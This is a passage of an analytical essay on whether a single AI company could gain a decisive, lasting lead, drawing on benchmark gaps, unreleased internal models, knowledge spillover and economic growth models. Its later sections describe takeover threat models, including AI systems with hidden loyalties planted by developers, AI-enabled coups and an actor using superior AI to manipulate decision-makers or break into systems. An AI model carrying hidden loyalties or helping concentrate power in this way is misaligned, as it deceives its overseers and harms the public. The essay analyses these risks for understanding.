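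OpenAI's lead varied widely. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. In August 2025, GPT-5 was 5.7 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, or about five months. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was only 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, or about a week, and the margins of error are far too wide to show which was better. Google, which had briefly held first place in November 2025, was about 6 points behind.

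Anthropic gained 16.7 points in those ten months, while OpenAI gained 11.3. This fits METR's finding, reported by Bot Mutiny, that progress sped up more at Anthropic than across all developers. If both companies continued at these rates for another year, Anthropic would be about 6 points ahead, or nearly six months of progress at OpenAI's pace. However, a company that is behind can copy what others have done, and it loses this advantage when it draws level. So public scores to June 2026 show Anthropic catching up, but give little indication of how fast it would move once it was ahead.

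### How soon everyone else gets the same abilities

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it or train it further. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were an average of three months, or about 7 points, behind the best closed ones. Its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives longer lags for particular skills. Open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly in September 2026, and six to seven months behind in cyber skills in October.

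These figures don't show that the gap is widening, because the measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, released only 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months before GLM-5.2, had already scored higher. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests, which would make an open model look closer to the leaders than it is in ordinary use.

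A lead of four to seven months gives little advantage at the present pace, but it could matter a great deal if progress sped up and the lead did not shrink, as in Kokotajlo's argument. Developers that far behind also still have dangerous abilities. Epoch reported in October 2026 that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A singleton has to prevent every serious threat to itself, so staying ahead of the second-best company would not be enough if widely available software can already produce such attacks.

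### Models that no one outside can use

Hanson expected teams to sell access to their improvements. AI companies do sell access to their models, but a company's best model may be one it does not sell, such as the internal model behind the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported to METR.

Anthropic has held models back before. The Indian Express reports that METR's list includes an unreleased model from 2022. But people at Anthropic still wrote all the code then, so keeping that model private did little to speed up the company's research. A private model that does a large share of the research is more like UberTool's private tools.

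Hanson expected secrecy to leave a project short of money. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by selling its older models while using newer ones internally. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI. If two companies started with equal revenue and grew at those rates, one would have almost three times the other's revenue after a year. Revenue pays for hardware, so faster revenue growth is a second way for one company to pull ahead, although customers can switch to a competitor much faster than a company can build a data centre.

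Competition limits how long a company can hold a model back. When rivals are a week apart on public tests, a company that waits several months to release its best model will probably lose customers. A company with a long lead could wait without losing many customers, because its older models would still be the best ones for sale. A longer lead therefore makes it easier to keep models secret, which could help the leader get further ahead.

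Unreleased models also make leads hard to measure. Suppose two companies have equally good public models, but one releases each model two months after finishing it and the other waits six months. The second company is really four months ahead. If both wait six months, the public comparison is correct, even though both have much better unreleased models. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth, because only Anthropic has let METR examine its internal models in this much detail.

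thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who adds that AI companies can use perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power with their models as an ordinary customer can. His figure is a loose one, but even a company with no better model than its customers could still get far more research out of it.

Companies sometimes share a model with only a few users. Before the public could use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic let the partners in its Project Glasswing use it to find and fix software flaws. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests that the model caused much of the rise. The partners used their early access for defence, but an attacker with the same access would have had many unfixed flaws to exploit.

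METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement published by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish called the information commercially sensitive and said that it could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. The commercial and safety reasons may both be sincere, and a company that keeps its methods secret for safety also protects its lead.

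### How knowledge still gets out

Secrecy at one company does not stop others from learning the same things, because researchers change employers and take their ideas and judgement with them. Anthropic is perhaps the clearest case of staff moves creating an equal rival. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and five years later its best public model had nearly the same score as OpenAI's.

Rivals can also find a method themselves once they know it works. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1. In January 2025, a month after the full version came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which Epoch says rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost. DeepSeek also published its training method, so other companies no longer had to work it out.

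Distillation, training a model on another model's answers, is faster still. It needs no access to the other model's weights or training methods. OpenAI said it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, so R1's quick arrival may be partly due to copying as well as independent discovery. Companies can refuse to serve customers they suspect of distillation, but the only sure protection is to keep the model private.

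Some of the shared work now concerns AI that improves AI. Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 482* describes AscendGYM, a benchmark from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. It tests how well AI can write kernels, the small programs that do a chip's basic calculations, for Huawei's Ascend chips. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese organisations can buy, so better software for the chips they can get is especially valuable. The institute released the benchmark, which gives every developer that uses these chips a scoring rule like the one Zelikman and colleagues had to write for STOP.

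These channels may spread less knowledge as AI takes over more of the research. A researcher who leaves a company cannot take its private model along, and may be much less productive without it. If an AI makes most of the discoveries, there may be no employee who understands them well enough to repeat them elsewhere. But the company's research ability would then be stored in the model's weights. A thief who copied them would gain overnight what a rival could otherwise get only by hiring hundreds of people, though the thief would still need enough hardware to run the model at scale.

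### A project that is no longer tiny

The leading AI projects of 2026 are far larger than the tiny project that starts the local takeoff Hanson doubted. Chan and colleagues write that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined.

Each of those programmes cost about 0.4 per cent of US output in its most expensive year. If the comparison is with those years, the AI companies together are spending more than 0.8 per cent of US output, or about 0.2 per cent of the world's. A company responsible for a fifth of this would be spending 0.04 per cent of world output. Its spending would have to grow 1,250-fold, or double about ten times, to equal half of the world economy's present output. A team with a budget of a million dollars in 2008 would have needed about 25 doublings.

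Starting with a large company instead of a small project makes the premise about growth easier to satisfy, since the company needs 15 fewer doublings to reach the same size. It also weakens Hanson's argument that a small project could not produce enough innovations, because a large company can buy or develop many of them. But his other argument still applies, because the company must innovate faster than everyone else, including several companies that are now of similar size.

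A project this large also loses some of the advantages of a small one. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI prepares in secret. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market listing in history, which requires it to tell investors a good deal about its business. It also depends on other companies for chips, electricity and capital, and any of them could refuse to supply it. Governments know where its data centres are. A takeover by such a company would be more like a very powerful company or state escaping the limits that others place on it than a surprise from an unknown laboratory.

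### From a research lead to lasting power

The strongest recent arguments that one developer could dominate start with AI labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched human experts at AI research and cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer's hardware could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands these companies now employ. A rival with similar hardware and a similar model could do the same, so the leader's advantage depends on how long rivals take to catch up.

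Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, distinguished three types of intelligence explosion in 2025. In the first, AI improves only its software. In the second, it also improves chip designs. The third also includes the factories that make the chips and the industries that supply them. They thought the software type was the most likely to concentrate power in one company, because it needs no new factories. The third type would need help from more companies and would favour countries with a strong industrial base.

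In another essay from that year, Davidson asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone. It could if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger and more advanced, because the country that starts first can then keep extending its lead.

How far one country pulls ahead depends heavily on how soon the others follow. Suppose a country produces a quarter of world output, and AI lets it double its economy in a year, then in six months, then in three. The rest of the world follows the same path but starts a year later. After 21 months, the country produces about 61 per cent of world output. If the rest of the world starts only three months later, its share is 40 per cent. Both cases require mines, factories and power stations to eventually double within three months, which is far more doubtful than doubling the efficiency of software.

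A small group might also seize power inside a country. Davidson and two co-authors argued in 2025 that coup leaders have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that does their work could remove this check. Davidson and his co-authors worried about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with loyalties that their developers have hidden, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable models. Hidden loyalties might be especially hard to remove if an AI that had them helped to train its successors.

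Exclusive access already exists on a small scale, as Project Glasswing shows. The other two dangers require AI that can do much of the work of an army or a government, which no current system can do. Even a successful coup would give the group control of only one country. To form a singleton, the group would then have to outgrow or defeat the other countries, or persuade them to join.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, argue more generally that states, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none is vastly better than the rest at planning and carrying out its plans. An actor with far better AI could persuade key decision-makers, break into computer systems or replace people whose consent it once needed with machines. They present these as possibilities and do not estimate how large a lead each would require.

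### What might stop a leader

Physical production is the most obvious obstacle to one developer pulling away. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains and some projects need regulatory approval. While a leader waited for new factories and data centres, rivals could copy its software or develop their own.

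AI might also become superhuman in a few subjects long before it is superhuman in general. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, where success is easy to measure. A company could be far ahead on these tasks without a comparable lead in diplomacy, manufacturing or war. Cyber skills are an important exception, because a computer can check whether an attack works.

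Hanson's forecast leaves plenty of time for rivals to respond. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, by a writer much more worried than he was, quotes his 2023 summary of his views. Hanson wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards the economy might double every few months or faster. Even if it doubled every three months, a fixed four-month lead would still be modest.

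Events in 2026 test only part of this forecast. METR's results suggest that AI research at one company has sped up well before the world economy has, which is a mild form of the uneven growth that Hanson doubted. But the company's rivals have also improved quickly, and its public models are not clearly better than theirs. For one company to end up in control, Hanson would have to be wrong about spillover as well as timing.

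Rivals may act before they know how large a lead will become. Chan and colleagues warn that a state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to threaten or attack the leader first. Sabotaging a data centre would be much easier than matching the model inside it. The risk of attack makes a peaceful rise to dominance less likely, but it doesn't make the outcome safe, because a war over AI could itself be a catastrophe.

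The leader's own government is better placed to intervene, because it can inspect the company, regulate it or take it over, but it has to know what is happening to act in time. Chan and colleagues note that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside seeing it, since current reporting rules either don't properly cover AI that a company uses internally or don't say what the company must report. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. METR's full report, which runs to about 100 pages, is the most detailed outside account of how fast a leading company is moving, but the public cannot read it. According to thezvi, the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the information from Anthropic.
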